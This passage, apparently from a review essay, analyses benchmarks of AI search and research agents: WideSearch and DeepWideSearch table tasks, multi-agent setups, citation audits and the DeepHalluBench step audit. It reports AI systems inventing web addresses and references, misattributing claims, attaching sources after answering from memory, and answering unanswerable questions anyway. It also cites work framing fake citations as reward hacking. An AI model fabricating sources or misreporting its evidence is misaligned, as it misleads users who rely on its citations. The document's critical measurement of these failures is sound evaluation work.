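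Neither the success rate nor the average F1 shows whether errors become more frequent as a table grows. An agent can fail nearly every table because it makes errors at a constant rate per cell, or because it fails completely on the hardest tasks. A better test would keep the subject and sources the same and vary the number of rows.

### Deep questions with broad answers

Lan and colleagues made the 220 questions of DeepWideSearch by converting existing ones in two ways.

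Eighty-five of the questions extend a deep question by asking for a table about its answer. For example, one deep question gives clues that point to the badminton player Lin Dan, and the extended version asks for his competition results from 2010 to 2020, with the tournament, result and match details. Annotators designed each table and searched the web for its contents.

For the other 135, they started from a WideSearch table about a named entity and replaced the name with a question whose answer is that name. An agent collected facts about the entity from official websites, and a model used them to write the question, which had only one possible answer and took at least one extra search to solve. Seven annotators then checked and refined the results. The table stayed the same, so the existing answer key could be reused.

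The best system got 2.39% of the tables completely right. Lan and colleagues compared models answering from memory with the same models inside agent frameworks that let them search and visit pages, to see what search contributes. They measured whether an answer identified the hidden entity, which they call core-entity accuracy, and how well it filled in the table.

Search helped more with the entity than with the table. In the WebSailor framework, GPT-5's core-entity accuracy rose from 58.4% to 74.3%, but its cell F1 rose only from 21.7% to 26.0%. In most other combinations of model and framework, cell F1 fell:

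| Model | From memory | OWL | Smolagents | WebSailor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.7% | not reported | 20.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.9% | 20.4% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1% | 28.8% | 18.5% | 25.3% |

Technical problems partly explain why a model with web access can do worse than the same model without it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agents returned an invalid table, made an incorrect tool call or stopped early in 24% of cases. Context overflow, in which the accumulated text exceeds what the agent can handle, occurred in about 25% of cases. Smolagents also did little reasoning before each search, so its queries were imprecise.

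Not all of these failures add false claims. When a search went wrong, some agents concluded that the task was impossible and returned an empty table, which has an F1 of zero but contains no hallucinations. Others identified the correct entity but filled in the table from memory without searching for its contents, which produced outdated or inaccurate cells. F1 doesn't distinguish missing cells from wrong ones, though the difference would matter to a user.

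The results also depended strongly on how Lan and colleagues made the question. The percentages below are averages for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without search.

| | Made from a broad task | Made from a deep question |
|---|---|---|
| Average cells per table | 519 | 248 |
| Average steps to find the entity | 4.55 | 3.22 |
| Core entity correct | 88.8% | 33.3% |
| Cell F1 | 34.8% | 9.0% |

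On the tables made from deep questions, the models failed to identify the entity two-thirds of the time. This is direct evidence against the claim that models are reliable on deep tasks and fail only on broad ones. It also shows how an error in the deep part of a task causes errors in the broad part. An agent that identifies the wrong badminton player can report that player's results correctly and still get almost every cell wrong.

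A rough calculation suggests that failures to identify the entity account for about 15 of the 26 points between the two groups. It assumes that a table about the wrong entity scores zero. The models' cell F1 on tables about the right entity would then be about 39% for the tasks made from broad tasks and 27% for those made from deep questions. If the models had identified the entity in 88.8% of the tasks made from deep questions, as they did in the other group, they would have scored about 24% on them instead of 9%.

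The remaining difference could have many causes, because the groups differ in subject and table size as well as depth, and less may have been written about an obscure entity. The number of steps is also a poor guide to performance here, since the models did much better on the group that takes more steps. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the riddles added to broad tasks were easier to solve. The rest of the request may also give away a riddle's answer, because the required columns can hint at the table's subject.

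### Dividing the work among several agents

The rows of a table seldom depend on one another, so several agents can fill them in at the same time. In the WideSearch experiments by Wong and colleagues, the main agent had no fixed instructions about how to divide a request. The other agents worked in parallel, each with its own context. Cell F1 rose for all seven models, by 3 to 7 percentage points. Four of them illustrate where the gains came from:

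| Model | Precision, alone | Precision, team | Recall, alone | Recall, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.4% | 68.6% | 55.3% | 60.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 65.1% | 69.2% | 51.3% | 58.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.8% | 67.2% | 49.8% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.3% | 57.1% | 37.2% | 41.0% |

For every model, recall improved more than precision. This bears on Manus' hypothesis about the context window, because if a crowded context were the main cause of false entries, agents with shorter lists should make far fewer of them. But the share of wrong cells fell only from 35% to 31% for Kimi K2 and didn't fall for DeepSeek-R1. The test doesn't isolate the effect of a shorter context, because the main agent still had to assemble one long table. The agent teams also ran about two to four times as many searches, so some of the gain may come from the extra searching.

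In *WIDESEEK-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a better controlled comparison. They trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to act both as a lead agent and as the agents it directs. The lead agent can't search and can only delegate. During training, all the agents that worked on an answer shared a reward based mainly on whether the answer matched the answer key. Xu and colleagues also trained a version that works alone, with the same data and tools but a higher limit of 50 turns.

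On WideSearch, the team of agents reached a cell F1 of 40.0%, compared with 28.1% for the single agent. On seven sets of ordinary questions with short answers, the team led by only 2 points (59.0% against 57.0%), so dividing the work helped much more on broad tasks than on narrow ones. It barely raised the share of perfect tables, which was 0.4% for the team and 0.3% for the single agent.

When Xu and colleagues let a single untrained model take more turns, its score soon levelled off. Adding parallel agents kept raising the trained team's score up to ten agents, the most they tried. The untrained team did worse with ten agents than with fewer, probably because the lead agent couldn't reconcile conflicting reports.

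Splitting a task among agents can therefore make results worse when the agent in charge is weak. In *Table-as-Search*, Lan and colleagues found that a team of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents had a cell F1 of 45.7%, while a single agent had 49.9%. To remedy this, they kept the results in a shared table outside the agents' contexts. A planner adds a row for each candidate, and the empty cells show what still needs searching. With this table, the Gemini team reached 52.7%.

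For Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking, the same experiment improved precision as well as recall:

| Setup | Cell precision | Cell recall | Cell F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 54.6% | 44.6% | 48.6% |
| Team | 63.6% | 51.9% | 56.6% |
| Team with a shared table | 68.0% | 58.8% | 60.5% |

The share of wrong cells fell from 45% to 32%, a much larger drop than in the original WideSearch runs. This supports the idea that an overfull context causes false entries. The drop was probably larger because these agents could keep only 64,000 tokens in context and relied on summaries of the rest, so a single agent could lose more information.

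More searching doesn't seem to explain the benefit of the shared table. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the better of two attempts with the table beat the best of four ordinary team attempts, with similar or fewer tool calls. The shared table also helped Claude more on larger tasks, adding 1.7 points on fairly large tables and 13.3 on the largest. However, that comparison divided only 50 tasks among five levels of difficulty, and the larger tables also concern different subjects.

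The planner's skill mattered more than the searching agents' skill. Replacing a strong planner with a much smaller model reduced cell F1 from 48.0% to 22.9%. Weakening the searching agents to the same degree reduced it from 57.8% to 45.0%.

Teams also did better on some deep questions. On BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese-language counterpart of BrowseComp with 289 questions, GPT-5 scored 56.5% alone and 62.9% as a team. A deep question often leaves several candidates to check, and agents can check those in parallel too. A team's higher score therefore does not prove that breadth was what made the task hard for a single agent.

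### Scores in 2026

Agents have improved greatly on both kinds of benchmark. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), by a team from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, lists scores for the same models on both:

| Model | BrowseComp | WideSearch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.8 | 86.3 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.2 | 83.3 | 8.9 |
| Sage S2.1 Flash | 91.2 | 81.5 | 9.7 |
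| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 6.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 88.3 | 77.2 | 11.1 |

The WideSearch column most likely shows cell F1. OpenRouter (2026), a company that sells access to models, ran the benchmark itself. Its best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol with up to 25 rounds of searching, had a cell F1 of 84.0%, close to the 83.3 in the table.

Every model in the table still scores 7 to 11 points higher on the deep benchmark than on the broad one, but this doesn't mean that the models are more reliable on deep tasks, because the benchmarks are scored differently. BrowseComp uses the share of questions answered correctly, whereas WideSearch's cell F1 gives partial credit and penalises both omissions and false entries. *Fetch-then-Explore* (2026), which tests three models on both benchmarks, likewise reports accuracy for BrowseComp but row and cell F1 for WideSearch. The WideSearch equivalent of BrowseComp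 accuracy is the share of tables that are entirely correct. A model that gets 84% of cells right could still make at least one error in most tables, so the gap may be much wider under that measure.

The order of the two scores has also reversed since 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, working alone, scored 29.1% on BrowseComp-ZH, which tests depth, and had a cell F1 of 57.9% on WideSearch, which tests breadth. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores were 27.8% and 51.0%. The comparison isn't exact, since the 2026 scores come from the English BrowseComp, but a gap that reverses within about a year is unlikely to reflect a fixed weakness of language models.

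One possible reason is the emphasis of training. *SearchArt* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on synthetic search tasks, and the model's score rose from 61.0 to 70.1 on BrowseComp but only from 61.1 to 64.0 on WideSearch. Suitable training does improve broad search, however. Xu and colleagues compared training on broad tasks, deep tasks and an equal mixture of the two, with the same number of examples each time, and the mixture gave the best results on WideSearch.

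Complete rows remain difficult even when agents get nearly all the cells right. *Ko-WideSearch*, a Korean benchmark from 2026, tested twenty web agents and reports, for example, a cell F1 of 92.8% but a row F1 of 53.7%. The few wrong cells must therefore be spread across nearly half the rows. More searching and spending did not close the gap. The agents usually got dates and names right and failed most often on free-text cells, so a table's error rate depends on the kind of information it contains as well as the number of cells.

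## Audits of citations in research reports and literature reviews

WideSearch has an answer key for every table, but a research report or literature review usually has none, so auditors check its citations instead. They can check whether each cited source exists, whether the citation gives the source's details correctly, and whether the source supports the claim. Most audits check only one of these, although a system can do well on one and badly on another.

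### Dead links and invented ones

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited when answering DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Two, from Google and OpenAI, were deep research agents, which plan, search and read in repeated rounds before writing a long report. The other eight were language models with a search tool.

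A program requested each web address. If the request failed, the program looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed and has since disappeared. If there was no copy, the researchers counted the address as invented. They did not count error 403 as a failure, because publishers often use it to block automated visitors.

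The table lists the systems by how many addresses they cited. The second and last columns follow from the totals for the 100 questions.

| System | Addresses per question | Failed to open | Invented | Invented addresses per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.0 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o, search version | 3.9 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, search version | 4.0 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.3 |
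| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.4 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.1 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.4 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Google's deep research agent | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, the test covered 53,090 addresses from ten systems, but the counts for these ten add up to only 23,269. The larger number probably includes addresses from other systems whose answers come with DRBench. Rao and colleagues left out 13 of the 23 systems. For three of those 13, the program had labelled every address as invented, which the researchers took as a sign that no real web search had happened. The range of 3% to 13% therefore describes ten systems from three companies, all models from 2024 and 2025.

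### Whether more citations mean more invention

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of the addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. The agents also cited far more sources, but the pooled rates are weak evidence that models fabricate more on broad tasks, because Google's agent supplied 73% of the agents' addresses and so largely determined their rate. OpenAI's agent cited more addresses than any of the search models but had a lower rate than six of them.

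Without Google's agent, the table suggests the opposite relationship. The four models that cited three or four addresses per question invented 5.4% to 8.8% of them, while the five systems that cited between 6 and 41 invented 3.0% to 4.8%. That doesn't show that citing more sources makes a system more reliable either, because the four models with few citations are all OpenAI models of similar age, and each of their rates comes from only 300 to 400 addresses.

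Google's products allow a slightly closer comparison, because Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in the table both with ordinary search and as a deep research agent. The agent cited seven times as many addresses and invented them at nearly three times the rate. But it also searched in more rounds and combined more material. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may have blended patterns from several real addresses into plausible new ones, and that OpenAI's agent may have avoided this by citing only pages it had opened. They could not test either idea without access to the systems.

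Rao and colleagues also cite results from a second set of questions, ExpertQA, as evidence that more citations do not bring better ones. GPT-5.1 produced 46 addresses per question, of which 8.5% failed to open, while Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 11, of which 4.2% failed. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest failure rate, 9.4%, with only 28 addresses per question. The researchers also took these addresses from the search tools' records, not the text of the answers, so the failures probably reflect an outdated search index more than invention.

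The audit can't settle the question because it compares different systems, and each chose its own number of sources. It does show that the number of errors depends on how many sources a report cites as well as on the error rate. A report from Google's agent would contain about 15 invented addresses, compared with one or two in a report from OpenAI's agent. If Google's agent had matched OpenAI's rate of 3.5%, its longer reports would still have contained about four each.

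### Whether the rates are lower bounds

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented web addresses as conservative lower bounds, but they acknowledge in a footnote that gaps in the Wayback Machine's archive raise the rates. If a real page disappeared before the archive saved it, the program counts its address as invented.

Temporary failures can also inflate the rates. The main audit treats a page as not working if it returns a "too many requests" error or the connection fails. When the researchers opened a sample of such addresses from ExpertQA in a real browser, 99% of those with the "too many requests" error and 52% of those with a failed connection led to working sites, some of them behind a paywall or a block on automated visitors. If the archive has no copy of such a page, the method can count a live page as invented.

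Other measurement errors lower the reported rates. Some websites respond to a nonexistent address with a general page instead of an error, so an invented address can appear to work. Ignoring 403 errors could also hide some invented addresses, but probably very few, because 99.7% of the sampled addresses that returned that error belonged to working sites. Nobody has measured all of these effects on DRBench, so the true rates could be higher or lower than reported.

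The archive provides good evidence that some models invented addresses. Around 110 addresses from the four OpenAI search models failed to open, and none had an archived copy. For the two Claude models, about 60% of the failed addresses had one. If the OpenAI models had cited real pages that later disappeared, the archive should have saved at least a few.

### Letting models check their links

Rao and colleagues turned their method into a tool called urlhealth and gave it to three models. The models answered 435 ExpertQA questions and could replace any URL that failed the tool's check.

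| Model | Failed without the tool | Failed with the tool | Tool could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but "under 1%" is too optimistic. The paper's more detailed breakdown classifies 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably invented and another 0.6% as dead. It covers every address the model proposed, possibly including some it later removed, which may explain the difference. The tool also left 10% to 20% of addresses unclassified, usually because a site blocked it. In the browser test, 11% of similar addresses were dead, and the same rate among the unclassified addresses would add one or two percentage points to the failures.

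A tool that checks web addresses helps only if the model acts on the results. In a preliminary test, the small model GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5% of the addresses still did not work.

The tool checks only that a page exists, so a model's score improves when the model replaces an invented address with a real but irrelevant page, even though the citation is now a misattribution instead of a fabrication.

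### Whether the source supports the claim

DRBench measures support by comparing the content of a cited page with the claim in the report. According to Rao and colleagues, DRBench found that the page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's deep research agent and 94% of those by Claude with search. OpenAI's agent has the lowest rate of support, although it also has one of the lowest rates of invented addresses.

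The two measures allow a rough estimate for OpenAI's agent. Of every 100 addresses it cites, about 10 fail to open, including three or four that are invented. If the 78% support rate applies to the 90 that open, about 20 of those pages don't support the claim. Unsupported claims would then be five or six times as common as invented addresses, and a user wouldn't find them by checking only that the links open.

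Other tests also found that citations more often failed to support a claim than pointed to a source that didn't exist. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of research tasks drawn from real use of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. In 2023, Liu and colleagues examined four search engines that write their own answers and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. These scores use different units and grading rules, so they do not show a trend over time.

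A real source may fail to support a claim because the model wrote the claim before choosing the source. Rao and colleagues cite a study by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations in search-based answers were "post-rationalized", meaning that the model answered from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match. An audit will still pass such a citation if the document happens to support the claim.

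### References from memory

Most early audits tested closed-book models. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Of the references that did exist, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number. About 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were therefore both real and free of substantive errors.

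Newer models can still give unreliable references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4% across models. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses contained a fabricated reference and 31.8% were correct in every field. The remaining third must be abstentions or real papers with wrong details. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate but answered only about half the time, so roughly a fifth of the references it gave were probably fabricated.

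An audit's hallucination rate can depend more on how it separates wrong details from invented papers than on which model it tests. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models and searched for them in three databases. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year matched a real publication, and counted everything below 80 as hallucinated. The rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

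Most of the references that scored below 80 were just below that threshold. Another model with web access checked 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. With a threshold of 65, the hallucination rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 drops from 56.8% to 22.8%, and no model's rate exceeds 24%. Only 6% of the references that Naser counts as hallucinated had no detectable resemblance to any publication in the databases. The models mostly garbled real papers, which matches the "real but degraded" category described earlier.

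Some references also cannot be checked. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a fabrication rate of 17.87% for legal citations under a neutral prompt. It attributes this relatively low rate partly to the many legal citations that could not be verified and so were not counted as fabricated.

References that models repeat are more likely to be real. In Naser's data, 28.6% of the references that a model gave in only one of three attempts matched a real publication, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. When three or more models gave the same title, it was real 95.6% of the time. A model tends to invent different titles on each attempt but repeats the papers it remembers well. Keeping only repeated references therefore reduces fabrications, but it also discards real papers that a model recalls only occasionally.

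### Longer lists of references

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the common claim about breadth. The study asked nine open models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer-science topics, without access to outside sources. It made each request in eight citation styles, which produced about 12,000 references per model. A program compared each reference with the OpenAlex database, and another model checked doubtful cases by searching the web. Human annotators reviewed a sample of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

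All nine models got a smaller share of titles right as the list grew. The averages below give each model equal weight.

| References requested | Titles right, average | Titles right, range across models | Wrong titles per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.7% | 22.0–57.1% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 35.6% | 12.7–43.4% | 6.4 |
| 15 | 30.1% | 10.9–40.2% | 10.5 |

The per-item error rate for titles thus rose from 55% to 70%. If it had stayed at 55%, the longest lists would have contained 8.3 wrong titles instead of 10.5. About 70% of the increase from 2.8 to 10.5 wrong titles therefore comes from the larger number of items, and the rest comes from the higher error rate.

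More than half of the titles were already wrong in lists of five, which doesn't fit a threshold at the eighth or ninth item. If the first five references in a longer list are as accurate as a list of five, about 27% of the titles in positions 6 to 10 were right, and about 19% in positions 11 to 15. Accuracy would therefore fall fastest in the first half of the list. Chen and colleagues also report that the first two references were the most accurate, with a sharp drop after them.

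They conclude that models use up their most reliable memories first. This rarer-items explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of length itself or of pressure to reach the requested number.

When the number of requested references rose from five to fifteen, the share of correct titles fell from 45.8% to 40.2% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 57.1% to 32.5% for the base version of Qwen3-30B. This reversed the models' ranking, so a benchmark with only one list length could rank either model first.

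Authors were harder to get right than titles. When asked for 15 references, no model gave the correct authors more than 14% of the time, or got every field right in more than 8% of references. The citation style made almost no difference. All of these models are small by current standards, and none could search, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often a commercial research agent would make mistakes.

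### Obscure topics

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) always asked for ten references but varied the topic, from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. They tested 38 models on 24 topics and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether its details matched a real publication and whether it was relevant.

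For 16 models whose size is public, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model), apparently in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a quality of 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.18 on a topic with a hundred. The list has ten items in both cases, so its length can't explain the difference.

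The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. Size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of works on the topic adds 18 percentage points. The larger contribution from size supports the suggestion by Kalai and colleagues that a neural network can store a title badly even if the title appears often in its training data. But the number of works only roughly indicates how often a paper appears in training text, so the formula may understate the effect of rarity.

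Stronger models maintain the quality of their references on more obscure topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the 38 models, had an average quality of 0.85, with almost no correlation between quality and the number of works on a topic. Yet it scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout. At the other extreme, Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on a political science topic, eight of which were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

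One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, the commercial service that checked the references. The others compared the service's results with those of human reviewers and found that they agreed in 94% of cases. In every disagreement, the service had failed to confirm a real paper because the reference had at least one wrong detail. If these errors are more common with obscure papers, the effect of obscurity is somewhat smaller than it appears.

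Other audits found the same pattern with different measures of familiarity. Naser reports hallucination rates of 26.6% for artificial intelligence and 50.1% for structural engineering, where less work is openly available online. All ten models he tested also did worse when asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones, by 19 percentage points overall. In a study by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar disorders.

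These differences are at least as large as the effect of tripling the length of the list. A request for forty papers on a popular subject may therefore produce a lower rate of hallucinated citations than a request for ten on an obscure one.

### Papers that a review leaves out

An auditor who checks only the references in a review can't find the relevant papers it omits, and most topics have no complete list of papers to compare it with. The auditor can use the reference list of a good human-written review instead, but that list may also omit relevant papers.

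The references that models get right tend to be to well-known papers, which suggests that they miss lesser-known ones. In Naser's audit, the median real reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, whereas the typical paper in the four fields had 50 to 100. Smith and colleagues found that the median correct reference from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the much larger 405B version. A bigger model therefore recalls more of the lesser-known papers but is still more likely to recall well-known ones.

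Algaba and colleagues found a similar result with 274,000 references that GPT-4o suggested for 10,000 papers. Only 40–50% of the references existed, and around 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. Even if every reference in such a literature review were real, the review could still leave out most of the relevant work. An agent with a search tool can find less-cited papers, but only if it keeps searching after it has found the highly cited ones.

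### Invented references in published papers

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three series of language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and found at least one invented reference in 295 of them. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. An investigation of submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, reported hallucinations in 60 of 300 sampled papers (cited in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, 2026).

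Counts of invented references are smaller in other fields. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education. At SIGCSE TS, the main conference in the study, the count rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. However, one paper at a smaller conference contained 7, so a single careless author can change such totals considerably.

*GhostCite* (2026) points out that authors cited papers with wrong names and years, and even papers that did not exist, long before language models. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues, in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references in scholarly databases and on Google Scholar, and used the share without a match before late 2022 as a baseline for ordinary mistakes and gaps in the databases. They attribute the excess since then to AI.

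| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate of 146,932 invented references for 2025 assumes that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. Part of the excess could have causes other than AI, such as recent papers that the databases had not yet added. But the excess was larger in fields and papers whose wording suggested more use of AI, which supports the researchers' interpretation. They consider their figure conservative because they accept any reference with a real title, even if its other details are wrong.

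Journal review removes few unmatched references. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of them were still there when a journal published the paper. Most affected papers contained only a few. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points.

The ICLR figure of 20% is a share of papers, while the arXiv figure of 0.39% is a share of references, so the two are not directly comparable. The arXiv papers cite about 30 works each. If every reference had an independent 0.39% chance of being invented, 11% of papers would contain at least one invented reference.

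These counts can't show how often a model hallucinates, because nobody knows how many of the references came from AI. The 0.39% on arXiv could mean that models supplied 1% of all references and invented 39% of those, or that they supplied 10% and invented about 4% of those. Authors will also have deleted some invented references before submitting, which makes the models look more reliable than they were.

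The task is also unknown. An author may have asked for a single source for one sentence or for a complete bibliography of forty papers, and the published reference list would look the same. The small number of invented references in most papers could come from narrow requests or from broad ones that the author mostly cleaned up. The rising total doesn't show that models are getting worse. In Naser's audit, GPT-5 mini hallucinated 11.4% of references and its predecessor GPT-4o mini 45.3%, but the number of invented references would still rise if authors asked for more than four times as many references.

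## Audits of each step a research agent takes

A citation audit examines finished text, so it can't show whether an error began in the agent's plan, its searches or its notes. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, audited whole runs instead. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, applies the same audit to 50 open-ended requests for a report and 50 questions that call for a single answer, so it compares something like breadth with something like depth.

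### How the audit works

The six agents were the deep research products of Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok, and an open-source agent from Salesforce. Some commercial agents show their work only on a web page, so Zhan and colleagues wrote programs that read the page and sort its contents into rounds. Each round has a plan, a search and a summary, and the final report counts as the last summary. A language model then splits the user's request into separate requirements, the plans into single actions, and the summaries into atomic claims.

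To check a claim, the program cuts the retrieved pages into passages of 15 sentences and picks the five most relevant. A small language-inference model accepts the claim if it finds, with more than 99% confidence, that one of the passages supports it. All other claims go to a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The program first compares a claim in the final report with the pages the report cites for it. If those don't support the claim, the program checks it against everything else the agent retrieved. It labels the claim a misattribution if an uncited page supports it, or a fabrication if nothing does. Claims in the earlier summaries can also pass if they follow from claims the program has already verified.

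The audit therefore measures whether the pages an agent retrieved support its claims. A correct claim made from memory counts as fabricated if none of those pages mentions it.

Zhan and colleagues tested the first check on claims that people had labelled. It gave the right verdict on 94.0% of 659 general claims and 86.2% of 279 scientific ones. It found the evidence for 95.6% of the supported general claims and 88.3% of the supported scientific ones. If it missed evidence as often in the agents' runs, about 4 to 10 points of a reported 22% error rate would come from claims that the sources support. The lower figure is more plausible, because an agent typically retrieves 100 to 200 pages, whereas in the tests the check had to find the evidence among at least 50,000 documents. The check also accepts some unsupported claims, which lowers the reported rate. These tests don't cover the second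 check, which separates fabrication from misattribution.

### Four kinds of error

| Kind of error | Name in the paper | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | Claim hallucination | Share of claims that the agent fabricated or misattributed |
| Flawed actions | Action hallucination | Share of actions that are irrelevant, repeat earlier work or rely on an earlier false claim |
| Neglected restrictions | Restriction neglect | Share of the user's requirements that no action addresses |
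| Unused evidence | Noise domination | Score from 0 to 1 for ignoring relevant passages in favour of less relevant ones |

The paper counts all four as hallucinations, but only the first consists of false or unsupported claims. Neglected restrictions and unused evidence are failures of coverage. For example, if a user asks for full-time jobs and the agent never checks the hours, it has neglected a restriction, even if everything it reports about the jobs is true.

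Zhan and colleagues chose their tasks using the average of the four measures. They ran Gemini's agent on about 330 requests from three existing benchmarks and kept the 25 from each benchmark with the worst scores. Two benchmarks supplied the open-ended requests, and the third, BrowseComp, supplied single-answer questions. The researchers made the remaining 25 questions by changing a detail in answerable ones so that no answer would fit. In a question about an African-born footballer, for example, they changed his zodiac sign from Taurus to Scorpio.

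The results therefore come from tasks that provoke errors, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. The selection may also put Gemini at a disadvantage, because the other agents had no part in choosing the tasks.

| Agent | Unsupported claims | Flawed actions | Neglected restrictions | Unused evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 22% | 1.7% | 19% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI | 22% | 4.6% | 4% | 0.31 |
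| Perplexity | 22% | 3.1% | 19% | 0.39 |
| Qwen | 23% | 2.0% | 11% | 0.24 |
| Grok | 27% | not visible | not visible | 0.48 |
| Salesforce | 32% | 2.9% | 29% | 0.10 |

The agents fabricated 10% to 15% of their claims and misattributed 7% to 21%. OpenAI's and Grok's agents had the highest fabrication rates, while Salesforce's agent misattributed more than a fifth of its claims. A user can correct a misattribution by finding the right page among those the agent retrieved, but none of those pages supports a fabricated claim.

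An agent can do well on the average of the four measures without being truthful. Salesforce's agent makes many more unsupported claims than Perplexity's, but it has a better (lower) average, 0.185 against 0.208, because it leaves little of its evidence unused. Zhan and colleagues suggest that it retrieves a narrower and safer set of pages in the first place.

The figures for planning are less certain than those for claims. Grok's web page shows no intermediate steps, and if another agent's page shows only some of them, a requirement the agent addressed can look neglected. For flawed actions, the researchers had no existing test set for measuring the judge's accuracy, so they refined its instructions by checking its output by hand. The instructions are lenient, telling the judge to assume that searches in progress will succeed and to always accept steps such as summarising or formatting.

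### Questions with one answer or none

On the answerable single-answer questions, accuracy ranged from 0% for Qwen and Salesforce to 28% for OpenAI. The paper also reports how often each agent said there was no answer, so readers can work out how the agents failed. The table is based on the assumption that both sets of figures describe the same runs.

| Agent | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: answered anyway |
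|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 14 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 17 |
| Qwen | 0 | 13 | 12 | 18 | 7 |
| Grok | 6 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 23 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

Salesforce's agent has the highest overall accuracy, at 40%, but it got none of the answerable questions right. It declined 20 of the 25 answerable questions and 20 of the 25 unanswerable ones, so there is no sign that it can distinguish between them. An agent that declined every question would score 50%, higher than any of the six agents.

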